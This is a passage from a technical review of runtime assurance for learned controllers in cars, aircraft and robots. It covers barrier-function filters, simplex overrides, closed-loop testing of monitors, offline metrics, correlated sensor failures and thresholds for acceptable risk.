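Engineers can calculate the safe set in advance, or the vehicle's computer can simulate the backup manoeuvre at every step and check that it ends safely. Calculating in advance saves computing time during driving, but for complicated machines the result is often much smaller than the true safe set. Simulation works better for these machines, but long forecasts are sensitive to noise. The original design also requires a provably safe backup controller, which is difficult to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) removes this requirement. The computer checks each new backup plan, and if the latest one fails, the machine can follow the last one that passed. In one simulation, 15 aircraft crossed a circle and stayed 1,500 feet apart.

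A shield is a filter for reinforcement learning, in which a controller, called an agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. One kind of shield removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses, and another replaces the agent's choice if it is unsafe. Engineers can use each kind during training, after it, or at both stages.

Filters based on control barrier functions adjust the command gradually instead of switching. A barrier function h is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside it. At every step, the filter chooses the command u that solves

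minimise ‖u − u_network‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) + γ · h(x) ≥ 0

Here x is the machine's state, ḣ is the rate at which h would change under the command u, and γ is a positive constant. The condition allows h to fall quickly far inside the safe set but not at all at the edge. If the network's command already meets the condition, the filter passes it through unchanged.

### A car approaching an obstacle

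Take a car at distance d from a stationary obstacle, with speed v and maximum deceleration a. A suitable barrier is the distance that would remain after full braking:

h = d − v²/(2a)

With 20 metres available, a speed of 15 m/s (54 km/h) and braking at 6 m/s², the car needs 18.75 metres to stop, so h is 1.25 metres. If a switching filter checks every 50 milliseconds, the car covers 0.75 metres between checks. The filter can let the car continue until the next check, when h will be 0.5 metres, and must then brake fully.

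For this car, ḣ = −v(1 + u/a), where u is the acceleration and negative values mean braking. The barrier condition becomes

u ≤ a · (γh/v − 1)

If the network commands a constant speed, the filter starts to brake when h falls below v/γ. With γ = 10 per second, that happens at h = 1.5 metres, so in the state above the filter already requires gentle braking of 1 m/s². With γ = 1 per second, it starts at h = 15 metres, almost 34 metres from the obstacle. Engineers use γ to choose between early, gentle interventions and late, abrupt ones.

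All of this assumes that the numbers are right. If perception overstates the distance by 3 metres, the obstacle is really 17 metres away and h is −1.75 metres. The filter still calculates +1.25 and lets the car continue. Even if the car braked fully at once, it would hit the obstacle at about 16 km/h. The guarantee failed before the filter had acted at all, although the filter's program contains no mistake. Other small errors have similar effects:

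| What differs from the filter's assumptions | Distance left after full braking |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.25 m |
| The obstacle is 3 m nearer than measured | −1.75 m |
| The brakes achieve 5 m/s² instead of 6 | −2.5 m |
| The brakes respond 0.1 seconds late | −0.25 m |
| The obstacle is a person walking towards the car at 1 m/s | −1.25 m |

If the detector misses the obstacle, the filter has no distance to put into the formula. Ferreira and colleagues note that traditional monitors of a system's decisions are often designed on the assumption that perception is reliable.

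A margin helps with errors of known size. If engineers subtract 3 metres from the measured distance, a switching filter brakes at 21.75 metres and the first error in the table no longer causes a collision. But the car then brakes 3 metres too early whenever its measurement is right.

### What a formal guarantee adds

A proof about the filter covers every command the network could produce from every state in the safe set, including commands from a later version of the network, while a test covers only the commands the network produced during that test. For a rare error that no test has triggered, the proof is much stronger evidence of safety than a long record without accidents.

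The proof holds only if the machine starts inside the safe set, the state estimate and the model of the machine's motion are accurate enough, and the computer finishes each calculation in time. An acceptable command must also always exist. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. A filter that handles one danger at a time may avoid the ground but leave the permitted airspace.

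Some recent filters learn the barrier function from data because nobody can write one down for a cluttered room. In *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), the value of such a barrier occasionally became slightly negative on a real robot, and no guarantee applies while it is negative. The robot didn't collide, because the safety margin around the obstacles left some space and the filter steered it back. Engineers can check for this by logging h and counting how often it falls below zero, but the count is reliable only if the measurements used to compute h are accurate. In the car example, they would have logged a positive value.

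*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that a learned controller should keep its authority only while the assumptions supporting its behaviour hold. Monitors of the network's inputs and outputs help check those assumptions, but they are imperfect.

### What to count

Five quantities describe most of what a filter does:

| Metric | Definition |
|---|---|
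| Violations | Collisions or other breaches of a safety limit, per task and per hour |
| Intervention rate | Share of time steps in which the filter changes the command |
| Lost performance | Drop in completed tasks, or increase in time per task, compared with no filter |
| Unnecessary interventions | Share of interventions without which no violation would have followed |
| Computing time | Longest time the filter takes for one step on the machine's own computer |

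Violations per hour can fall just because the machine has slowed down. Suppose a delivery robot has 10 collisions in 100 deliveries of six minutes each, or one per hour. A filter that makes every delivery take twice as long and prevents no collisions halves the hourly rate, but the robot still has 10 collisions per 100 deliveries.

A low intervention rate may mean that the controller rarely makes mistakes or that the filter misses them, while a high rate may mean that the learned controller contributes little. In one variant tested in *Learning When to Act* (2026), the override acted in 80.6% of the steps of a pendulum-balancing task, so the result showed little about what the network had learned. Hobbs and colleagues also suggest measuring how much the filter changes each command and how large its safe set is, since a larger set gives the controller more freedom.

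To find unnecessary interventions in a simulator, a tester can rerun the scene from the moment before each one with the filter off. If a filter intervened 200 times and 40 of the reruns end in a collision, 80% of its interventions were unnecessary. Nobody can rerun a moment on a real aircraft, so the engineers of Auto GCAS instead calculated how much time was left before a recovery would only just clear the ground. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. From the results, the engineers decided that a recovery with less than 1.5 seconds left would not be a nuisance.

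The comparison between controllers with and without the filter also has to be fair. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, used the original code to try to replicate published comparisons of safe reinforcement learning. Some studies had given the unprotected agents a wider range of starting positions than the protected ones, or had tuned the settings only for the protected ones. Once Hamilton and colleagues removed such differences, almost all of the claimed improvements disappeared.

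### Keeping an aircraft on the runway

Boeing developed an experimental taxiing system in which a neural network uses camera images to track the centreline of a runway. Fremont, Chiu and colleagues tested it without an override and found conditions in which the aircraft left the runway (*Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, 2020).

*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) describes an override for this task. Three monitors estimate the aircraft's distance from the centreline without using the network. One uses satellite navigation, one uses conventional image processing to find the painted line, and one adds up measured accelerations. A selector takes the estimate with the highest confidence, and a decision program then issues a normal, slow or halt command. The slow command shortens the stopping distance and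 gives the network and the monitors time to improve their estimates, which avoids some needless stops on the runway. The team generated the selector and the decision program from formal specifications, with proofs that they were correct.

The team deliberately trained networks badly so that the override would be needed. It trained one only on morning images and ran it at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon. In the runs that Cofer shows, the override intervened to keep the aircraft safe. These runs show that the design can contain a bad network, but they don't measure how often it would. They also don't measure how often the override would stop an aircraft with a good network, which is what an airport would care about.

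The team later applied the design to collision avoidance between aircraft, again including a deliberately defective network. *Next Steps for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Cofer, 2023), a presentation of that work, also describes a formal analysis of Boeing's collision-avoidance network. The network always turned away from a dangerously close aircraft flying in the same direction, but it failed to turn away from an oncoming one at the minimum distance. A filter that compares predicted flight paths could catch this error even if no one had found it beforehand.

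### Robots around moving hazards

In robot experiments, *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) added a filter to a vision-language-action policy, a network that turns images and a written instruction into robot movements.

| | Without filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes with a collision | 65.62% | 27.27% |
| Episodes with recorded contact between robot and hazard | 53.85% | 13.17% |
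| Task completed | 62.93% | 61.38% |
| Task completed safely | 29.35% | 50.43% |

The filter hardly changed the share of tasks the robot completed, but it reduced the share of all episodes in which the robot completed the task unsafely from about 34% to about 11%. The completion rate alone therefore doesn't show the filter's effect on safety. The measured reduction in collisions also depends on how a collision is defined, with a factor of 2.4 on the broad count and 4.1 on the narrow one. Even with the filter, the robot collided in more than a quarter of the episodes.

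The same study compared its filter with two others. One of them, OSCBF, had a collision rate of 48.96% in a comparable setting. The filters represented the robot's body with different shapes, so the difference in collision rates doesn't show that OSCBF's method of controlling the motors is worse.

*Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* reports a test on a real ground robot in which both versions of its filter completed all ten obstacle courses, while the best planner without a filter completed seven. A difference of three courses in ten could easily be due to chance. *ORN-CBF* (2025) reports the same success rates, but for what appears to be the same experiment, so it doesn't independently confirm the result. *ORN-CBF* also reports that the filter ran on the robot itself 200 times a second, ten times as often as the planner, which supports the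 claim that the method is fast enough for real-time use.

### Agents that rely on the override

An agent that trains with an override may never learn to act safely without it, because the override prevents the consequences of its mistakes. To look for this dependence, Hamilton and colleagues trained 880 agents, using ten random seeds for each of 88 combinations of task, learning algorithm, override and training method. The tasks were balancing a pendulum and docking a spacecraft in two or three dimensions. They tested each agent 100 times with the override and 100 times without it.

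The table shows docking results for PPO, one of the two learning algorithms, with an override that simulated its backup manoeuvre. In some training runs, the agent lost a small amount of reward whenever the override intervened.

| Task and training | Docked with override | Docked without override |
|---|---|---|
| Two dimensions, no penalty | 92% | 34% |
| Two dimensions, penalty | 73% | 46% |
| Three dimensions, no penalty | 50% | 44% |
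| Three dimensions, penalty | 89% | 92% |

In two dimensions, the agents trained without a penalty clearly depended on the override. Without it, they did worse than agents that had never trained with an override, which docked in 47% of tests. The penalty reduced the dependence but didn't remove it. In three dimensions, the penalised agents didn't need the override, and on the pendulum neither the penalised nor the unpenalised agents needed it. Results varied between agents that differed only in their random seed. Hamilton and colleagues conclude that agents "sometimes" become dependent, and that training with an override always carries that risk.

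Docking success can hide unsafe behaviour. Unpenalised agents trained with a different override, which used a safe set calculated in advance, docked in 85% of tests with it and 83% without it, so they seemed not to depend on it. But without the override they broke a speed limit in 155 of an average 230 steps, compared with about 1 of 703 for penalised agents. Dependence is probably not the whole explanation, because agents trained with neither an override nor a penalty broke the limits in about half of their steps. Their training rewarded docking slowly and penalised arriving too fast, but did not penalise breaking the speed limits on the way.

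More recently, *CBF-RL* (2025) found similar results. It compared simulated agents trained with a barrier filter, a safety term in the reward, both, or neither. Agents trained with only the filter did well while it was active but much worse without it. In the paper's navigation test, only the agents trained with both reached the goal without a filter.

An override can also help an agent learn. *Learning When to Act* trained controllers to keep a system stable while sending commands as rarely as possible. When the paper removed the override and the associated penalty from training, the average interval between commands shrank in all three tasks, for example from 0.308 to 0.167 seconds for a cart balancing a pole. Because it removed both at once, the result doesn't show which one helped.

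A learned controller can depend on its filter without harm until a sensor fails, someone switches the filter off, or the filter has the wrong distance to an obstacle. A test report should therefore include the controller's results without the filter, even if nobody plans to run it that way. These results also show how much the system relies on the filter.

### When the safest command is to stop

The main objection to judging filters by violations is that a filter that keeps a robot parked will have almost no collisions. The objection also applies, less strongly, to any filter with a large margin. Ferreira and colleagues similarly argue that a rule comparing braking distance with the distance to any obstacle works for a factory robot, but that a car that stopped for every object its laser detected would hardly be usable.

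Results from Hamilton and colleagues show how misleading a count of violations can be. With SAC, the second learning algorithm, agents trained without a penalty or an override violated a limit in 40% of their steps in the two-dimensional docking task. Agents penalised for violations did so in only 1.8%, a large improvement by that measure. They docked in 0.5% of tests. (The designers of the tasks had chosen the rewards with PPO in mind, which partly explains the failure.)

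A filter that keeps a robot parked may prevent every collision, so one approach is to use metrics that also measure whether the robot reaches its goal. *Distilling Privileged Control Barrier Functions into RGB-Only Safety Filters* (2026), a study of robots navigating around people, counts a trial as a success only if the robot gets within a metre of its goal in 50 seconds or less without a collision. It lists timeouts separately from collisions and counts every failed trial as 50 seconds when averaging the time to the goal. A parked robot would therefore have a success rate of zero and an average time of 50 seconds, even if it never collided.

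A small push from a barrier filter can make the rest of a task fail. Supporters defend these filters as making the smallest change that preserves safety, but the change is smallest only at that moment. In *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment* (2025), a robot that had learned from human demonstrations worked near a person. With a barrier filter, which pushed it away from danger and often into positions unlike any in the demonstrations, the robot completed 43% of its tasks. With a filter that only slowed it along its planned path, it completed 80%. The second filter also took less time to compute, at 0.20 milliseconds per safety step compared with 0.64, although recalculating the planned path took about 5 milliseconds.

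A robot that can only brake along its path will wait forever if the path stays blocked. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) therefore lets the filter move the robot off the path, and trains the network on demonstrations that complete the same task along different routes. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes an earlier approach, Neural Simplex, in which the backup controller passes some information to the learned one to reduce unnecessary takeovers. Both approaches are meant to reduce how much interventions hurt performance, so that engineers don't have to shrink the safety margin to improve it.

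The designers of Auto GCAS answered the objection in their requirements, ranking "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. One pilot in a study of the system's development said that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch it off, and it would then prevent no collisions. For low flying, pilots can choose a mode with smaller margins, in exchange for less protection. Other machines call for a different balance. If a lift's doors reopen for no reason, the passengers lose a few seconds, so its designers can accept many false alarms to avoid closing the doors on someone.

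## Testing the whole system with and without the mechanism

A mechanism can improve a detector, a monitor or a controller without changing the number of accidents, because other parts of the car come between the network's output and a collision. A closed-loop test includes those parts and lets the network's outputs steer the car, which changes what its camera records next. An offline test on recorded images can't show this effect, because the recording stays the same whatever the network does.

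### Where a gain can disappear

Suppose a retrained detector makes 100 detections that the old version missed. If those misses were in isolated frames, the tracking software had already filled those gaps, so the car drives the same as before.

The planner can also make a correction irrelevant. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) describe braking controllers in which each object requires some level of braking and the car applies the highest level required. If a stopped lorry already requires the hardest braking, finding a pedestrian beside it makes no difference. To save computing time, their method examines at high resolution only the detections that justify the current action and the places where an unseen object would change it. On three driving datasets, the car's action matched the one chosen with full high-resolution perception in 97.5% to 98.7% of frames.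 At 20 frames a second, a mismatch in 2% of frames means 24 mismatches a minute, which could be harmless if they are scattered but dangerous if they all occur during one approach to a crossing. These tests were offline, and Kaul and colleagues note that in a closed loop the planner can sometimes compensate for an error by planning again.

A test of the monitor alone would count a correct alarm as a success even if it came too late to prevent a collision. For example, if a monitor flags a missed pedestrian when a car travelling at 50 km/h is 10 metres away, the car still hits the pedestrian at 26 km/h even if it immediately brakes at 7 m/s².

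Another part of the software can also override an alarm. *AutoAgent0* (2026) shows a simulated car approaching animals on the road. A monitor based on formal driving rules requested braking, but the software that chooses between plans gave the normal plan a higher score, and later braking did not prevent the collisions. In other cases the fallback is too weak. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) analyses 30 simulated runs that its monitor and backup controller failed to rescue. The fallback had activated in all 30, so improving it would probably have helped more than making the alarm more sensitive.

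Finally, the mechanism may slow the system down. At 50 km/h, a delay of 0.1 seconds adds 1.4 metres to the stopping distance on every approach, including those in which the detector was right. Suppose a mechanism with this delay prevents 2 collisions in 1,000 approaches, but in 5 others the car would have stopped with less than 1.4 metres to spare without the mechanism. The delay turns those 5 stops into collisions, so the mechanism increases the total by 3.

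### Running the same drives twice

In the basic procedure, testers run each scenario once without the mechanism and once with it, keeping the car, route, weather and starting positions the same. The runs are identical until the mechanism first changes a command. They then diverge because the car moves differently and other road users react to it. Closed-loop results can also vary between repetitions of the same scenario, so testers should repeat each one with several random seeds and treat the repetitions as a group, not as new scenarios.

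The following results for 1,000 scenarios are invented:

| | No collision with mechanism | Collision with mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| No collision without mechanism | 925 | 5 |
| Collision without mechanism | 40 | 30 |

The mechanism avoided 40 collisions and caused 5, so the total fell from 70 to 35. The five new collisions may have a common cause, such as a car behind that failed to stop. Testers should also count how often the mechanism intervened in the 925 scenarios that ended safely either way. Those interventions prevented no collisions, so if there were 60 of them, the car braked unnecessarily more often than it avoided a collision. For the 30 scenarios that ended in a collision both times, testers should also measure the speed at impact, since slowing from 50 to 26 km/h may save a life without changing the number of collisions.

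Two additional runs help explain the result. In the first, the mechanism runs but cannot change any command, so any difference from the run without it comes from the delay it adds, provided the simulator models computing time. Many simulators pause the simulated world while the network computes, which makes even a slow mechanism seem instantaneous. In the second, the simulator gives the planner the true position of every object. If the car still collides in 25 scenarios, improving the detector alone is unlikely to prevent those collisions.

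A fair test must also exclude unavoidable collisions. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) therefore scores a braking monitor only on simulated collisions that a reference braking rule could avoid. With a braking vehicle ahead, the monitor failed to command braking in 75 of 140,292 such cases, all of them slow approaches to a stopped vehicle. With crossing traffic, it commanded braking in 26,276 of 34,663 cases (76%).

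These figures count brake commands, not collisions avoided, and a command can come too late. The test with a vehicle ahead also assumed that the car was already tracking that vehicle reliably, which removes one of the main ways perception can fail. The estimate of needless braking is much less precise than the estimate of misses. Only 18 trials in that test required no braking, and the monitor braked in 4 of them (22%, with a 95% interval from about 9% to 45%). A test can therefore include a huge number of scenarios and still measure one kind of error very imprecisely.

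### How the set-up can flatter a monitor

SelfOracle, an early monitor for driving networks, shows why simulated driving alone does not make a closed-loop test of a mechanism. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019) describes how it uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder learns from images of normal driving, so a large reconstruction error suggests that the scene is unfamiliar. Engineers fit a probability curve to the errors from normal driving and set the alarm threshold to give a chosen false-alarm rate. At 10 to 13 frames a second, a rate of 1 in 100 frames means a false alarm every 8 to 10 seconds on average, and a rate of 1 in 10,000 means one every 13 to 17 minutes.

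The experiment consisted of 72 simulated drives with three driving networks on three tracks, in normal conditions and in rain, snow, fog and changing light. The driving was closed-loop, and the simulator put the car back on the track after each crash. The researchers scored the monitor afterwards, on the recorded images, so its alarms never slowed the car. The test could therefore measure whether an alarm came before a crash, but not whether responding to the alarm would have prevented the crash. At the test's top speed of 30 mph, stopping at 7 m/s² takes 1.9 seconds even if the brakes respond immediately, so an alarm less than about 20 frames before the crash would have been too late for a full stop.

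ThirdEye, a later monitor than SelfOracle, uses information from inside the driving network. *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) compares both monitors with predictors based on the driving network's uncertainty. It reports that the main criticism of SelfOracle is that it has no information about how the driving network processes an image and is connected to that network only through their shared training data.

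*Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tests a monitor connected to the car's brakes. The monitor is a small network that reads the internal values of an end-to-end driving network and predicts whether the planned path will lead to a collision. If the predicted risk is high, the car brakes to a standstill. The tests used NeuroNCAP, a simulator that gives the driving network camera images close to real video, generated from reconstructions of real scenes. The collision rate of UniAD, one of the driving networks, fell from 63.9% to 23.7%. This is direct evidence that the alarms came early enough for braking to help, which SelfOracle's test did not provide.

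The choice of scenarios limits how far the result applies to ordinary driving. NeuroNCAP concentrates on dangerous encounters, and collisions made up 50.4% of the samples on which Xiong and colleagues scored the monitor. At a threshold that detected half of the collisions, 95% of the monitor's alarms were correct. On the real recordings in nuScenes, between 46.5% and 63.1% of alarms were correct at the same detection rate, depending on the driving network.

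The simulator's figures imply a false-alarm rate of about 2.7%. If only one plan in 10,000 led to a collision and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 1 alarm in 535 would be correct. A test made up of emergencies can show that a monitor helps in an emergency, but testers need ordinary scenarios to measure how often the car stops when there is no emergency. They can combine the two by weighting scenarios by how often they occur, as O'Brien and colleagues do.

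The result depends on the fallback as well as the scenarios. When nearly two thirds of the unmonitored runs end in a collision, braking is usually a good idea, so a useful comparison would be a car that brakes in every scenario. If that car avoids as many collisions as the monitored one, the benefit comes from the braking rather than from the monitor's predictions. Stopping is also a better response to a stationary obstacle than to an oncoming vehicle. A simulator cannot reveal rear-end collisions if there is no traffic behind the car or if the simulated drivers always stop in time.

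The response should also match the kind of error. Ferreira and colleagues advise that when a monitor detects a type of object the network has never learned, the recovery should not depend on getting a better prediction. For example, if the car only runs the same detector again on the next frame, the detector could keep failing in the same way until the car reaches the object.

### Whether offline scores predict driving

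Closed-loop tests are slow. Schreier, Renz and colleagues (2023), in *On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving*, needed three days on one graphics processor to test a detector in simulated driving, but only about four minutes to calculate its offline scores. Offline scores could replace much of the simulated driving if they predicted its results. To check this, researchers test a set of networks both ways and calculate the correlation between the results. A correlation of 1 (ignoring the sign) means the two results move together perfectly, and 0 means they show no such relationship.

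In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 steering networks and had them drive through a simulated town. Schreier and colleagues placed 16 lidar-based detectors in the same driving system, and *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* relates detection scores to collisions in simulation. *Scalable Offline Metrics for Autonomous Driving* (Aich, Kulkarni and Ohn-Bar, 2025) compares 82 variants of one end-to-end design. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for driving networks.

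| Study | Offline score | Result of driving | Correlation, ignoring the sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codevilla and colleagues | Squared steering error, front camera | Trips completed | 0.39 |
| | Squared steering error, three cameras | Trips completed | 0.77 |
| Schreier and colleagues | Average precision | Collisions | 0.90 |
| | Average change in the planned path | Collisions | 0.77 |
| | Change in the path's end point | Collisions | 0.65 |
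| *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* | Mean average precision | Collision rate | 0.70 |
| | Detection score with added safety terms | Collision rate | 0.93 |
| Aich and colleagues | Steering error in three classes (left, straight, right) | Driving Score | 0.22 |
| | Error weighted by the network's uncertainty | Driving Score | 0.69 |
| Wang and colleagues | NAVSIM score | Driving Score | 0.90 |

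The correlation was only 0.39 because the front-camera recordings came from an expert driver who stayed in the lane, so they contain few views from a car that has started to drift. Adding side-camera recordings, which supply such views, raised the correlation to 0.77. An average error can still hide a mistake that causes a crash. Codevilla and colleagues describe two networks with similar steering errors, one of which completed most of its trips while the other crashed in every trial, typically because it turned at the wrong moment or in the wrong direction.

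Detectors seem easier to judge offline than steering networks, but the results of Schreier and colleagues probably make collisions look easier to predict from offline scores than they are. They calculated the scores from logs of the same drives in which they counted the collisions, and a developer who uses a separate dataset has less relevant data. Their 16 detectors were also eight designs, each tested halfway through training and at the end. Differences between half-trained and fully trained detectors may be easier to predict than the small gain from adding one mechanism.

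The planner-centred scores did worse than average precision, which is a reason not to rely on them alone. However, Schreier and colleagues used a single planner and measured only how far its planned path moved. They did not test PKL or TIP, the metrics based on the planner's probabilities and preferences. Giving nearby objects more weight raised average precision's correlation with collisions from 0.90 to 0.955, which supports weighting errors by their relevance, but it lowered the correlation with the Driving Score.

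The Driving Score, which two of the five studies use as their main result, is a poor measure of harm. It multiplies the share of the route the car completes by a penalty for each infraction. In the version that Wang and colleagues describe, hitting a pedestrian multiplies the score by 0.5. A car that completes the route but hits a pedestrian therefore gets 50 out of 100, the same as a car that harms nobody but gets stuck halfway. This helps explain why progress along the route predicted the Driving Score best (0.83) of the four parts of the NAVSIM score tested, and avoiding collisions predicted it worst (0.45). The eight networks also had almost the same collision scores, between 97.8 and 99.5 out of 100, so the weaker prediction doesn't mean that collisions matter less than progress.

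NAVSIM's score combines collisions, lane departures, progress and comfort over a few seconds of simulated movement in which other road users follow their recorded paths. Its correlation of 0.90 is based on only eight networks, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.5 to 0.98. Wang and colleagues report a rank correlation of −0.36 between the older displacement error and the Driving Score for seven networks. Their published table gives −0.14, but both correlations are too weak to be useful.

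They also blame slow driving for the biggest change in ranking. The SafeDrive network had the best collision score but came fifth in closed-loop driving. This explanation is doubtful because the Driving Scores in that comparison follow a protocol that reports slow driving separately instead of lowering the score for it. Also, in the offline test, two of the networks that later ranked above SafeDrive had made less progress than it did.

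Aich and colleagues found that the NAVSIM score predicted driving less well than their uncertainty-weighted error. The two studies don't necessarily contradict each other, since one compares different published systems and the other compares variants of a single design, many of them deliberately impaired by switching off some of their units. Aich and colleagues also tested small real vehicles. The uncertainty-weighted error predicted driving best in short scenarios with traffic lights and crossing objects, but an unweighted error correlated better with the Driving Score on longer outdoor routes.

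Together, the studies support using offline scores to discard poor candidates, but not to estimate how many collisions a mechanism prevents. That estimate requires comparing the same system with and without the mechanism, and a correlation across networks only shows how different networks rank. If the mechanism is a monitor, its detector's offline score cannot measure the difference, because the score is the same whether or not the monitor is switched on.

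### Two channels that fail together

Engineers often add a second detector or sensor, called a channel, so that one can find a pedestrian the other misses. If each channel misses 1 pedestrian in 1,000 and their misses are independent, both miss the same pedestrian once in a million encounters. If the misses have a correlation ρ, the probability that two channels with the same miss rate p both fail is

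P(both miss) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

For p = 0.001, this gives:

| Correlation between misses | Both channels miss |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.001 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 |

A correlation of 0.001, which would be negligible in most research, doubles the number of joint misses. At 0.1, joint misses are about 100 times as common as they would be with independent channels.

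This can happen even if the two channels share no components. Suppose 1% of encounters are difficult, for example because the pedestrian is far from any street light, and each channel misses 9% of pedestrians in those encounters and about 0.01% in the others. Each channel still misses 1 in 1,000 overall. Even if the channels fail independently within each group, both miss the pedestrian in 0.09 × 0.09, or 0.81%, of the difficult encounters. That is about 1 in 12,300 of all encounters, a correlation of 0.08. Testing for independence only in daylight would not reveal this correlation.

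Engineers can measure the correlation by running both channels on the same labelled encounters and counting how often both miss the same person. In 100,000 encounters, each channel in the example misses about 100 people. If the misses were independent, engineers would expect 0.1 joint misses, so finding ten would be strong evidence of a correlation of about 0.1. Finding none would not prove independence, because they would expect only about one joint miss if the correlation were 0.01.

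A modest correlation between monitors' misses can look harmless when each monitor misses often. The misses of the runway monitors of Dario and colleagues overlapped slightly more than chance would predict. If each pair is equally correlated and there is no additional three-way effect, the overlap corresponds to a correlation of about 0.07. This makes little difference there because each monitor missed about four fifths of the errors. Between two channels that each miss 1 in 1,000, the same correlation would make joint misses about 70 times as common as independence predicts.

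Adding a different kind of sensor is more promising than using an ensemble of networks trained on the same images, but the new sensor won't necessarily fail independently. In Kidd and Spivey's night-time tests, two of the three cars had radar and two failed to slow for reflective strips, so at least one of the cars that failed had radar. Ferreira and colleagues recommend backup sensors against sensor faults, but argue that they cannot deal with familiar objects that have unfamiliar attributes, such as pedestrians in winter clothes. This may be too sweeping, since a laser scanner can measure the distance to a person in an unfamiliar coat, although a network that interprets the laser data may still fail to recognise the person.

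The rule for combining the channels also matters. If the car brakes when either channel reports a pedestrian, it misses only the pedestrians whom both channels miss, but it also brakes for the false alarms of both. If it brakes only when both channels agree, it has fewer false alarms but misses every pedestrian whom either channel misses. With independent channels that each miss 1 in 1,000 pedestrians, requiring agreement almost doubles the miss rate of a single channel, to about 1 in 500.

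Different mechanisms can overlap in the same way as different sensors. To measure the overlap between two mechanisms, A and B, testers need four sets of runs. With invented figures:

| | Without B | With B |
|---|---|---|
| Without A | 70 collisions | 45 collisions |
| With A | 40 collisions | 35 collisions |

B prevents 25 collisions on its own but only 5 once A is in place. Houben and colleagues expect mechanisms to be combined, so testing each one separately can overstate what it adds. Someone deciding whether to install B in a car that already has A should use 5.

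### What driving on real roads can add

Real driving removes the doubts about simulated images and simulated road users, but it seldom isolates the effect of one mechanism. For example, cars did better in the American Automobile Association's night-time track tests in 2025 than in 2019, but carmakers may have changed cameras, networks and braking software in between. The improvement is therefore evidence about the cars as a whole, not about any one change.

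Crash rates from public roads are even harder to interpret. Suppose a fleet of automated cars has two injury crashes per million kilometres and human drivers in the same city have four. The lower rate might come from a better detector or a good monitor, but also from lower speeds, easier streets or a policy of parking in heavy rain. A fair comparison needs the same roads, times of day and definition of a crash. Even then, it estimates the safety of the whole fleet under its operating rules and can't show whether the monitor contributed.

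Individual interventions are more informative when it is clear what would have happened otherwise. In 2016, Auto GCAS pulled up an F-16 whose pilot was unconscious, so nobody in the cockpit could have done it instead. Interventions by a car's monitor are rarely this clear, because the driver might have braked a moment later or the pedestrian might have stepped back.

Carmakers can also run a mechanism in "shadow mode", in which it records when it would have intervened but cannot affect the car. This gives a realistic estimate of how often it raises an alarm in ordinary traffic, which simulated emergencies cannot provide. Shadow mode doesn't show what would have happened after an intervention, such as whether the car behind would have stopped.

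On the road, the closest equivalent to a paired simulation is to install the mechanism through a software update in a randomly chosen half of a fleet and compare the two halves over the same weeks. Random selection spreads differences in drivers, weather and routes roughly evenly across the two groups. Crashes are rare, so comparing crash rates may require an enormous amount of driving. Hard braking is more frequent and can be compared much sooner, but an increase could mean that the mechanism is preventing collisions or raising false alarms, so someone has to review the recordings to find out which.

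## Deciding whether the evidence is enough

A test may show that a monitor reduces how often a car fails to react to a pedestrian from 1 in 400 encounters to 1 in 1,000, but it can't show whether that rate is acceptable. Willers and colleagues acknowledge in their conclusion that nobody has settled when a safety concern has been mitigated enough. Many of their methods produce a performance figure, but often no analysis can determine the value at which the network becomes safe. They therefore want standards bodies to pool experience and agree on thresholds. Until that happens, anyone who approves a car has to choose a threshold and decide whether the tests show that the car meets it.

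### Where a threshold comes from

The thresholds most closely tied to injuries come from a risk budget for the whole car. Suppose a carmaker allows missed detections to stop its emergency brake from reacting to a pedestrian at most once per million hours of driving. If the brake has to act for a pedestrian once per 1,000 hours, it may fail in at most 1 of every 1,000 such encounters. A detector that misses 1 in 400 exceeds this limit, so a monitor must catch at least 60% of the misses, early enough for the car to stop. The threshold depends on traffic as well as the budget. If encounters turn out to be twice as frequent, the limit falls to 1 in 2,000 and the monitor must catch at least 80% of the misses.

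*A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) suggests setting the budget for the whole system from regulators' requirements or from human performance, and mentions a target of 100 times safer than the average driver. An emergency brake works together with a driver, so the natural human baseline is the same drivers without the brake. Dividing the budget between two channels is harder, because a difficult scene can make both fail, and Zhao and colleagues call this an open challenge.

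Other thresholds rest on agreement alone. A committee set the hardware targets in ISO 26262, such as 10 FIT for the strictest level. An agreed value is useful because a team can't adjust it after seeing its results, but meeting it limits injuries only if someone has connected the measured quantity with harm.

### How much driving a rare event requires

Suppose a car completes n independent trials without a harmful event. If the probability of harm in each trial is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

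(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

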